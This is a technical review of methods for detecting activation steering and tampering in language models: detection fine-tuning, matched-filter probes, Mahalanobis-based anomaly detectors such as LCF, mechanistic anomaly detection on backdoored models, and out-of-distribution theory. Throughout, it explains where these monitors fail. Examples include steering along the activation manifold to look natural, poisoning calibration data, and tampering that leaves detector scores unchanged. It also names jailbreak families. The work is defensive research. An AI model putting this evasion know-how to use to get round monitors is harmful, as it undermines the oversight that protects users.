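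For a given length, the push that raises $s$ the most points along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which is the direction LDA estimates. If the model had learned an ideal matched filter, it should therefore detect LDA vectors more easily than any others in the table, but Gemma detected only 9% of them. The vectors may be poor estimates, because the researchers had only 17 prompts per concept in a space of thousands of dimensions. Otherwise, the model has probably learned a cruder template that doesn't allow for how much activations normally vary in each direction.

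Measurements inside Gemma support the idea of a template. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tracked the difference between steered and clean activations from layer 28, where the concept vector was injected, to layer 41, the last layer. They averaged the final differences over the training concepts to get a "detection direction". For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. The layers in between rotate different concept vectors towards a common direction, which the model turns into a report.

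They also fitted a formula that predicts the rotated shift from the original vector, then added the predicted shift directly at layer 41. The probability of detection was 0.50, the same as with a normal injection. Adding the original vector at that layer gave 0.33, and random noise gave 0.31. Clean prompts already produced about 0.35, so the predicted shift had a real but moderate effect. Before fine-tuning, Gemma rotates vectors in a similar way but towards a different direction, which suggests that the training redirected an existing computation.

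### How much of the narrowness was taught

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that their trained model recognises certain directions rather than anomalies in general, and this fits the evidence on that model well. It is less clear that training on known tampering has to produce such a narrow detector, because their training data actively discouraged a broader one.

The roughly 800 noise examples taught the model to answer that there was no injection, and the response templates in the paper's appendix reinforced this. All five positive templates name a concept, as in "Anomaly detected: {concept}", so the model never learned to report a disturbance it couldn't identify. The negative templates include "My activation space appears normal", which is false if someone has just injected noise. A vector from PCA, with a cosine of 0.29 to the training direction, may have resembled this noise more than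 a concept. Labeling noise as no injection made sense for a study of whether models can read the content of an injection. But a security monitor needs to detect noise too, since Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusals.

A monitor can learn to detect a random vector. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) injected one fixed random vector into Qwen3 14B, choosing at random whether to add or subtract it. The visible text gave no clue to the choice, but a monitor trained on such examples learned to tell whether the vector had been added or subtracted. This is the easy case, because the monitor was trained on the same vector it was tested on. The experiment doesn't show that a monitor can detect a random vector that was absent from its training.

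*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) comes closer to the training that a general detector would need. It trains models to report which of ten sentences has a vector injected at its tokens. In one version, the vectors are random Gaussian noise, so the model has to learn to detect noise.

Part of the failure to detect noise may nevertheless come from the models themselves. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested a model without detection training and found that concept vectors raised the probability of answering "yes" to a question about injection by 21.1 percentage points on average, while noise of the same length raised it by 0.24. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), models given random vectors did worse than chance at locating the injection among ten positions. Concepts may be easier for a model to report because its later layers already process them, whereas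 those layers may do little with a random vector.

Retraining Gemma twice, once without the noise examples and once with them labelled as tampering, would help distinguish these explanations. If detection of PCA vectors rose sharply, the original labels would largely explain the earlier failures. If it stayed near 1%, the obvious next step would be to train on a wider range of attacks, though each new family would need its own test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that fine-tuning may install a task-specific mechanism instead of revealing a general ability. A model could learn to report both concepts and noise through such a mechanism.

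### What the training costs

The training severely damaged Gemma's other abilities and did less damage to the Qwen models. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa recovered some of the loss by scaling down the added weights. At 90% of full strength, which they call a favourable setting, Gemma still detected every injection in the test. But its GSM8K accuracy was only 33.2%, which would be too low for most products. At 70%, GSM8K accuracy rose to 66.5% and detection fell to 77%.

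One might hope that a model able to detect steering would also resist it. To find out, the researchers took 150 factual questions, paired each with a plausible wrong answer, and steered the models towards the wrong answer at six strengths. All five models gave the wrong answer more often after detection training:

| Model | Detection rate after training | Steering success before training | Steering success after training |
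|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Some of the increase comes from how the test counts success. Strong steering often makes an untrained model produce nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, so they had more opportunity to give the answer the attacker wanted. An attacker would presumably prefer a fluent wrong answer, so the increase still matters in practice.

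The mixed results from five models don't establish a relationship between detection and susceptibility, though the paper suggests that better detection may go with greater susceptibility. The paper describes Gemma as the strongest detector, but Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections and had a much smaller increase in susceptibility. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5% and had the smallest increase of the five.

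The harmful-request test is more worrying. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. Steering towards compliance at the highest strength raised these figures to 19% and 55%. So 22 points of the final 36-point gap were already there without steering, and they probably reflect damage to the model's safety training. But steering also raised the trained model's compliance more than the original's, by 32 points compared with 18. Comparing the trained model with one fine-tuned on the ordinary instructions alone would show how much of this comes from learning detection.

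Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the lack of resistance to the fact that the signal behind the model's report does not cancel the injected vector. The model can recognise the vector when asked about it, but the vector still influences the answer. Detection therefore protects users only if something outside the model acts on it, for example by withholding the answer.

An operator can avoid much of the damage by not using the monitor's weights to answer normal requests. The monitors built by Oldfield and colleagues also use LoRA, but they switch on the added weights only after the conversation has finished. The original model writes the answer, and the monitor then reads the stored internal state and answers a yes-or-no question about it. This should preserve the model's abilities and its refusals, but the alarm comes only after the answer.

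For convenience, Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt the stored state by running the finished text through the model again. A tampering monitor that copies this design has to read the original state instead, because running the text through an untampered model would remove the evidence of tampering.

### Probes on known directions

A separate probe avoids fine-tuning. *SteeringFrames* uses such probes, although the attack there comes through the input, as a border around an image that reproduces the effect of a steering vector. Each probe measured activations at the last token of the prompt along one direction and raised an alarm when the value fell outside the range seen with an untrained border. This amounts to a matched filter without $\Sigma^{-1}$ that flags both unusually high and unusually low values.

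A border of random noise with changes of the same size set off the probes on at most 7% of prompts, so the high detection rates along each border's own direction (91–100%, with 5% false alarms) were not simply a response to an altered image. Probes for other personas often raised an alarm as well, because the persona directions overlap (cosines between 0.12 and 0.48). A small set of probes may therefore detect some unseen attacks that aim at related behaviour.

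Along the refusal direction, the monitor has a weakness that a better template wouldn't fix. The border trained to produce compliance moves harmful requests to where harmless ones normally lie along this direction, so a monitor that accepts both kinds of request as normal measures an ordinary value. The normal variation is about as large as the attack's effect, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio low even though the monitor measures the right direction. To detect the attack, it would need an expected value for that particular request.

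Random directions gave much weaker results than the trained ones. The researchers tried 100 random directions for each border, and the median detection rate ranged from 6% to 49% across borders. If a border moved activations only modestly and only along its own direction, a random probe's detection rate should stay close to its 5% false-alarm rate. The border with the 49% median must have caused a large shift that extended well beyond its chosen direction. A detector that combined measurements from many directions could detect such a shift without having the attacker's vector.

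## Modelling normal activations

An anomaly detector models normal activations, so unlike a matched filter, it doesn't need the attacker's vector. The designer runs the untampered model on ordinary requests, records its activations, fits a statistical model to them and sets the detector to flag any activations too far from the normal ones. The detector is less sensitive than a matched filter because it has to cover every direction at once.

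### Distance from normal

The usual measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation $h$, with clean mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

This is ordinary distance after whitening, the same rescaling that the whitened cosine uses. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose that a network has only two activations. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8:

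$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, and neither has a very unusual value in any single coordinate. Unlike $(2, 2)$, though, $(2, -2)$ breaks the usual pattern. For $(2, 2)$, $D^2 = (4 + 4 - 6.4)/0.36 \approx 4.4$, so $D \approx 2.1$. For $(2, -2)$, $D^2 = (4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36 = 40$, so $D \approx 6.3$.

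If clean activations are Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions, so the designer can set a threshold without any attack data. In this example, 0.1% of clean activations have a distance above 3.72. About 11% are at least as far out as $(2, 2)$, and about two in a billion are at least as far out as $(2, -2)$. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses the same rule to judge whether an update to a network's weights has introduced a backdoor.

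### What generality costs

Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and each adds its own random variation to the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$. On clean Gaussian activations, $D^2$ therefore averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of about 4,381. Tampering that shifts the activation by $d$ standard deviations raises the average by only $d^2$, so catching half of all cases requires $d^2 \approx 286$, or a shift of about 17 standard deviations. A matched filter with the right template can catch half at the same false-alarm rate when the shift is about 3.1 standard deviations.

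| Shift, in standard deviations | Matched filter with the right template | Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 17 | Over 99.9% | 51% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 88% |

The required shift grows with roughly the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so a model with 16 times as many dimensions would need a shift only about twice as large.

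Crude attacks can easily exceed seventeen standard deviations. A normal activation in 4,096 dimensions typically lies about 64 standard deviations from the mean, since $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. The weakest pushes that Korznikov and colleagues used were 0.75 times as long as an average activation. For a typical random vector, that is at least 48 standard deviations, so an ideal detector of this kind would catch nearly all of them. The estimate doesn't hold along directions of high normal variation, where the same push may be only a few standard deviations.

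### Too few examples for the covariance matrix

These figures assume Gaussian activations with a known mean and covariance. In practice, the designer has to estimate both from clean data, and a few hundred examples are not nearly enough for the covariance.

In 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Two hundred examples vary in at most 199 directions around their mean. In the remaining 3,897 directions their measured variance is zero, so the matrix has no inverse, and a new clean activation that differs even slightly in one of those directions would seem infinitely far away. Even with 8,192 Gaussian examples, the squared distances of new clean activations are about twice as large as they should be, and the chi-squared threshold would flag practically all of them.

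The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance $S$ with a much simpler matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\, m I.$$

Here $m$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method sets $\lambda$ from the data to minimise the expected error. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. But the added variance is partly a guess. In directions where activations vary very little, the detector will overestimate the normal spread and lose sensitivity, even though a push in those directions would otherwise be easiest to detect.

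Designers can also keep only some of the dimensions. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), fits Gaussians to the main principal components and applies shrinkage. It fits one Gaussian to malicious examples, so it isn't a pure anomaly detector. With 100 dimensions instead of 4,096, a shift of about 7 standard deviations is detected 50% of the time. However, a random push keeps only about 16% of its whitened length after the projection, so its total whitened length would have to be about 45 for the same detection rate. A push of a given length before whitening is also hardest to detect along the main principal components.

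A Gaussian model can also fit badly if normal activations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, or manifold. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adopts this manifold hypothesis and assumes that stronger steering moves activations further off the surface. If normal activations formed a ring, for example, its centre would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no normal activation came near it.

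*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model (the kind behind many image generators) on activations, so that it learns their shape instead of assuming one. A better model of normal activations might improve a detector, but the paper uses its model to make steering look more natural, and an attacker could do the same. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two ways of steering on simple tasks, such as working out which day comes four days after Monday. Ordinary steering, which moves activations in a straight line, took them far from the surface where normal activations lie. Steering along that surface produced outputs much closer to natural ones, and a distance-based detector would presumably have more trouble detecting it.

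### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, get round the shortage of data by using a very simple model for the thousands of coordinates in each layer and a full covariance matrix only for the few dozen layers. Their detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), needs 200 clean examples. It decides after the model has read the prompt and before it writes anything:

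1. At the last token of the prompt, LCF takes the difference between the residual stream at successive layers, $\delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$. This is what the layer in between has added.
2. It compares each coordinate of the difference with the mean and standard deviation on clean examples, and combines the results into one score per layer, $s_l = \lVert(\delta_l - \mu_l)/\sigma_l\rVert$. This is a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix. It ignores correlations, so it would give $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ the same score.
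3. It rescales each layer's score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean examples.
4. It computes a full Mahalanobis distance on the list of layer scores, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. A 32-layer model has only 528 distinct covariance entries at this stage, which 200 examples can estimate tolerably well.
5. To set the threshold, it leaves out one clean example at a time, refits the covariance of the layer scores on the other 199 and scores the one left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, for a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

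When a request exceeds the threshold, the service returns a safe fallback message. The calculation slows the model by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges below are across models:

| Threat | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (average over attacks) | 96–99% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks: "DAN" role-play template | 92–100% | 13–22% |
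| Jailbreaks: optimised suffixes (GCG) | 65.5–99% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks: softer role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Prompt injection: text instructions | 100% | 13–19% |
| Prompt injection: code hidden in coding questions | 43–100% | 13–19% |

These are good detection rates for a method trained without any attacks, but the false-alarm rates would be too high for most services. With a 12.5% false-alarm rate, LCF would refuse 125,000 of every million clean requests.

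Min and colleagues attribute the rate's overshoot of the 10% target to random variation in a sample of 200. But random variation should sometimes push the rate below the target, and all the reported ranges lie above it. A more likely cause is that the leave-one-out step refits only the covariance of the layer scores. The means and standard deviations of the coordinates still come from all 200 examples, which makes those examples look slightly more normal than new requests do.

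The backdoor averages leave out two of the 56 combinations of model, task and attack. In those two, about 77% of triggered prompts got past the detector. Including them lowers the average detection rate from 96% to 91% on Llama 3 8B and from 99% to 93% on Qwen 2.5 14B. Min and colleagues excluded them because the models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so clean and triggered activations looked alike. But an operator could easily face the same situation. If an attacker is already steering every request during calibration, an anomaly detector will learn to treat the steering as normal.

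LCF also reacts to unusual content. Plain harmful requests with no jailbreak set it off 27% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time on Qwen 2.5 14B. That may be useful in a safety filter, but it makes an alarm weak evidence of an attack on the model. Calibration on general instructions also did not work for email or coding questions. For the prompt-injection tests, the researchers recalibrated on 80 clean examples from the same kind of task, so a service with mixed traffic would probably need several sets of calibration data.

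Monitors trained on known attacks can be better at detecting those attacks. LLMScan learns from labelled examples of each attack on each model. Its average AUROC for jailbreaks was 0.16 higher than LCF's on Llama 3 8B and 0.03 higher on Qwen 2.5 14B, but it used 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt.

Hidden State Forensics is a set of classifiers trained on labelled examples, with a separate one for each threat. It is therefore not an anomaly detector, although *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as detecting abnormal behaviour. Average accuracy was 98.5% on jailbreaks and 94.7% on backdoors. In the only test on an unseen attack, a classifier trained on four kinds of jailbreak detected 92% of 200 prompts made by a fifth method, MasterKey. The normal examples were everyday instructions and the attacks were harmful requests, so the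 classifier may have learned to recognise harmful subjects, which would also appear in a new jailbreak.

### Normal outputs for abnormal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the model reached its output for the usual reason, rather than whether its activations look unusual. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group.

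Christiano's example is a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a robber replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras, the predicted picture would look the same. The proposal is to explain, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, why it normally predicts a visible diamond, then check whether that explanation still holds for a new case. Steering seems a natural target for this method because an injected vector is not part of the weights or the input.

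ARC acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory formal definition of an explanation. It suggested backdoors as a practical test because they make a model produce the same kind of output through two different mechanisms. It recommended that the defender commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried simpler statistical versions on "quirky" models. It fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when the prompt mentioned Bob. A detector trained only on easy prompts mentioning Alice then had to distinguish Bob's prompts from Alice's on harder questions. The first results were excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could do well just by flagging an unfamiliar name.

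Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detectors saw four of the Alice-like names in training and faced twelve others in the test, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a giveaway. Performance fell on most tasks. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC varied a great deal:

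| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On each arithmetic task, the best detector scored at least 0.97, but choosing the best detector and layer requires labelled anomalies, which a real operator wouldn't have. On the other tasks, Llama's results were close to chance, partly because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for three of them. It did learn the rules for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still failed. The science questions also had an unintended flaw, since over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the training data and over 99% were "false" in the test data.

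Johnston and colleagues found that a fairly simple ratio predicted how well detectors worked. It is the squared distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Running several detectors at once added little. Results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from a method that measures how isolated a point is from its neighbours, and at 0.99 with a count of unfamiliar sparse-autoencoder components. Detectors based on how much each part of the model contributed to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

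*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a new request by making many small random changes to the model's weights. It doesn't measure activations, partly because attackers can learn to imitate normal ones. After each change, the method records how well the model predicts the answers to a set of trusted examples and how well it predicts its original answer to the new request. If the request relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, these measurements should rise and fall together, so a low correlation suggests an anomaly.

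The method detected several types of language-model backdoor with an AUROC of at least 0.98, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from activation monitors. This is a clear improvement on the earlier results, although the tasks differ. The theory behind the method may not extend to steering. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must occupy directions in weight space that barely affect normal behaviour, but an injected vector needs no mechanism in the weights. Applying the method to steering would also require choosing whether to keep the injection running during the repeated tests. If they were run on a clean copy of the model, the vector would be absent and the answer would be the only evidence.

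### Testing requests in batches

Detectors can do better when they examine many requests together. Johnston and colleagues tried a score that whitens a set of unlabelled test activations and looks for a direction with unusually high variance. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If many anomalies share a direction, the detector can find that direction from the batch and recover some of the advantage of a matched filter.

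A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution. In 2026, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applied one to a model's activations, comparing a batch of incoming requests with an attack-free reference set. On a set of Llama 3 jailbreaks, the test did significantly better than standard two-sample methods. It also identifies which features differ, and these features split the jailbreaks into two nearly perpendicular groups, one with elaborate framing and one with direct requests.

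How much a batch helps depends on the share of its requests that are steered. If the monitor averages the activations of $m$ requests, and a share $p$ of them contain the same shift of $d$ standard deviations, the average moves by $p\,d\sqrt{m}$ of its own standard deviations. In a batch of 1,000 where every request is steered, a shift of 0.54 per request moves the average by the 17 standard deviations that the general detector needs. If 10% are steered, the required shift is 5.4. If only 1% are, it is 54, which is worse than checking requests one at a time. An adaptive test should do better than a plain average, but unsteered requests still dilute the signal. Batch tests therefore work much better against an intruder who steers all of a service's traffic than against one who targets a single customer, and they can raise an alarm only after the batch is complete.

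### From hostile inputs to injected vectors

None of these experiments tested an anomaly detector on injected vectors:

| Source | What the detector faced |
|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Backdoored weights, jailbreaks, prompt injection |
| Zhou and colleagues (trained on labelled attacks) | Backdoored weights, jailbreaks, false answers |
| Johnston and colleagues | Weights fine-tuned to follow a faulty rule |
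| Keenan and colleagues | Backdoored weights; in image models, also altered and unfamiliar images |
| *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* | Jailbreaks |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa did inject vectors, but they trained their detector on examples of injection.

Anomaly detectors could plausibly catch strong steering, because they depend only on how large a shift is relative to normal variation, not on what caused it. Adding a vector 0.75 times as long as an average activation gives a ratio of roughly 0.5 or more on Johnston and colleagues' measure of separation, at least at the layer where it is added. Few of their detectors did badly at ratios above 0.1.

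Mishra and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose activation was closest to the steered one. The best match was still far away and was usually the token already in the prompt. Steering apparently moves activations away from their normal position without bringing them near those of another prompt. However, the comparison covered only prompts of the same length, and distance from individual points does not establish that steered activations are outliers under a fitted Gaussian.

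A monitor that catches jailbreaks will not necessarily catch steering, because the two can change a model's activations differently. Mishra and colleagues also gave a model up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. As the number of examples grew, the model refused less often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A defence can also work against one attack and fail against another. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand internal perturbations complied with no harmful requests when the researchers forced its answer to begin with "Here", but it complied with 91% under steering. A jailbreak also adds strange text to the model's input, and a detector may be reacting to that text, whereas steering can leave the prompt completely ordinary.

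LCF subtracts neighbouring layers, so a vector added at one layer appears directly in only one difference. It cancels out of the later differences, leaving only the later layers' reactions to it. The other 27 to 47 layer scores may therefore look fairly normal, though a large enough jump in a single score could still cross the threshold. LCF also uses no activations after the last token of the prompt, so it can't detect steering that begins with the answer.

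The missing experiment would require few resources. Researchers could calibrate LCF on 200 clean prompts, then run new prompts with and without an injected vector, varying the vector's direction, strength and layer. Because the text would be identical in both runs, any difference in alarm rate would come from the injection.

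## What out-of-distribution detection can and cannot cover

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Researchers have studied it mostly on images. Their work is useful to a monitor's designer because it includes proofs about which unseen cases a detector can catch, and many tests on data that the detectors were not trained on.

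### Why no detector catches everything

Suppose a network has two independent activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An anomaly detector raises an alarm when the pair's distance from the mean exceeds 3.03, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. An attacker then overwrites both activations with a single value, chosen to keep the distance the same, so that $(2, 0)$ becomes $(1.41, 1.41)$. The tampered pairs all lie on a diagonal line where clean ones almost never fall. But their distances have the same distribution as those of clean pairs, so the detector flags 1% of them, which is no better than guessing.

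A rule that raised an alarm whenever the two activations were equal would catch all of these cases with almost no false alarms, but it would miss the attack if the attacker made the second activation the negative of the first.

A detector that reduces an activation to a single score normally gives many different activations the same score. If tampering only swaps activations for others with the same score, the distribution of scores doesn't change, and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This holds even if the designer knows the clean distribution perfectly. The example comes from *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021), which proves a general version.

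Some tampering would be hard to detect even with a detector built for it. In another of their examples, the tampering flips the sign of the second activation whenever it differs from the sign of the first, so the two signs always match. Half of clean pairs already have matching signs, so tampering only doubles the density there. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best possible detector would catch 2% of tampered pairs.

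A detector that scores single activations can't catch all unseen tampering, so its designer has to say which kinds it should catch. The theorem doesn't show that real attacks resemble the ones it covers.

### What the designer has to assume

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked how much the designer of a detector has to assume. In their setup, an algorithm receives $n$ clean examples and no outliers, then picks a detector from a class $\mathcal{H}$. They call detection learnable if, as $n$ grows, the expected error approaches the lowest error any detector in $\mathcal{H}$ could achieve, at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of clean data and outliers.

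If every combination of clean data and outliers is permitted, detection isn't learnable for any class that offers a real choice of detectors. Ruling out overlap between clean data and outliers doesn't generally help either. Clean examples leave gaps between them, and the examples don't show whether a gap contains other clean data or an attack.

There is also a positive result. Suppose that the designer considers only a finite number of clean distributions, in a bounded space. Detection is then learnable if and only if a "compatibility condition" holds for each of them. With $R_{\text{in}}$ for the false-alarm rate and $R_{\text{out}}$ for the share of outliers missed, the condition is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a single detector $h_\varepsilon$ in $\mathcal{H}$ such that, for every permitted distribution of outliers,

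$$R_{\text{in}}(h_\varepsilon) \le \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{out}}(h_\varepsilon) \le \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_{\text{out}}(h) + \varepsilon.$$

A single detector has to be nearly as good as possible both at avoiding false alarms and at catching each permitted kind of outlier.

This standard is very strict. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes a detector that never raises an alarm and one that always does, the lowest achievable value of each error, taken separately, is zero. The condition then requires a single detector with almost no errors of either kind. A matched filter that catches 99.8% of attacks with 0.1% false alarms would fail it, so a detector can be worth building even when the problem is "not learnable" in this sense. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC,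 so a better choice of threshold would not solve the problem.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) agree that a lack of overlap between outliers and clean data is not enough to make detection learnable, but they show that it becomes learnable if outliers always stay more than some distance $\tau$ from clean data. The detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a clean example it has seen and flag everything else. It never misses an outlier, and its false-alarm rate falls as it sees more clean examples.

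Steering may not satisfy this assumption, since Mishra and colleagues' theorem rules out exact matches but doesn't give a value for $\tau$. The number of clean examples required is also a problem. Covering a ball of radius $2\tau$ with balls of radius $\tau$ takes at least $2^{4096}$ of them in 4,096 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the same calculation gives about a million. The method is therefore practical only if clean activations stay close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream.

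A builder can use these results to write down an assumption, such as "tampering shifts the activation at layer 20 by at least 17 standard deviations, and our clean examples cover all the languages we serve". Someone else can then test both parts.

### When the wrong images looked more normal

A natural way to detect outliers is to train a generative model on clean data and flag anything it assigns a low likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that this method can fail in a surprising way. They trained Glow, an image model, on one dataset and measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode images from another. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

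| Training data | Bits for new images of the same kind | Bits for images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 dataset) assigned a much higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. Two other types of generative model did the same. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures than to new pictures of house numbers.

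Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. If one dataset varies less than another around a similar average, its images lie closer to the peak of the density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the related observation that typical samples may not lie in the region of highest density.

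If activations follow a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, their density is highest at the mean, but a typical activation lies about 64 standard deviations away. A detector that flags only large distances would therefore miss an attack that replaced activations with their mean. Even pulling activations 10% of the way towards the mean would reduce the average squared distance from 4,096 to about 3,318, more than eight standard deviations below its normal average. Adding a lower threshold would catch both attacks with almost no extra computation.

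Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the image results to estimation error. They argue that a house number should have zero likelihood under the CIFAR-10 distribution, because nobody would expect to find one in the dataset however many images it contained, and that the models estimated this likelihood badly. The error can be very small overall. Suppose there are a million real images and 10,000 outliers, and a model wrongly gives the outliers 1% of the total probability. Each outlier is then slightly more likely than each real image, although the model still produces real images 99% of the time.

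However the dispute is resolved, a model that generates realistic activations, such as the diffusion model described earlier, may still be a poor detector. Designers can find out whether it works only by testing it on tampered activations.

### Training on some outliers to catch others

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). The researchers fine-tuned working classifiers on normal examples and outliers together, training them to label the normal examples correctly and to spread their probability evenly over all labels for the outliers. At test time, they treated low confidence in every label as a sign of an outlier. They tested the classifiers on other outlier datasets without tuning them for those datasets.

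The table shows the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers for images and 90% for text:

| Normal data | Outliers in training | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Web images | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Web images | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 finer categories) | Web images | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | Images from other categories | 66.3% | 14.0% |
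| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Movie reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The improvements are large, and some carried over to very different outliers. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural images as outliers, but its false-alarm rate for emojis and other icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Other tests were probably easier than they look, because the web images used as training outliers came from a collection of 80 million. The researchers removed any that also appeared in CIFAR, but the rest likely included scenes and textures like those in the test sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an update to a standard benchmark, requires training and test outliers to have no categories in common.

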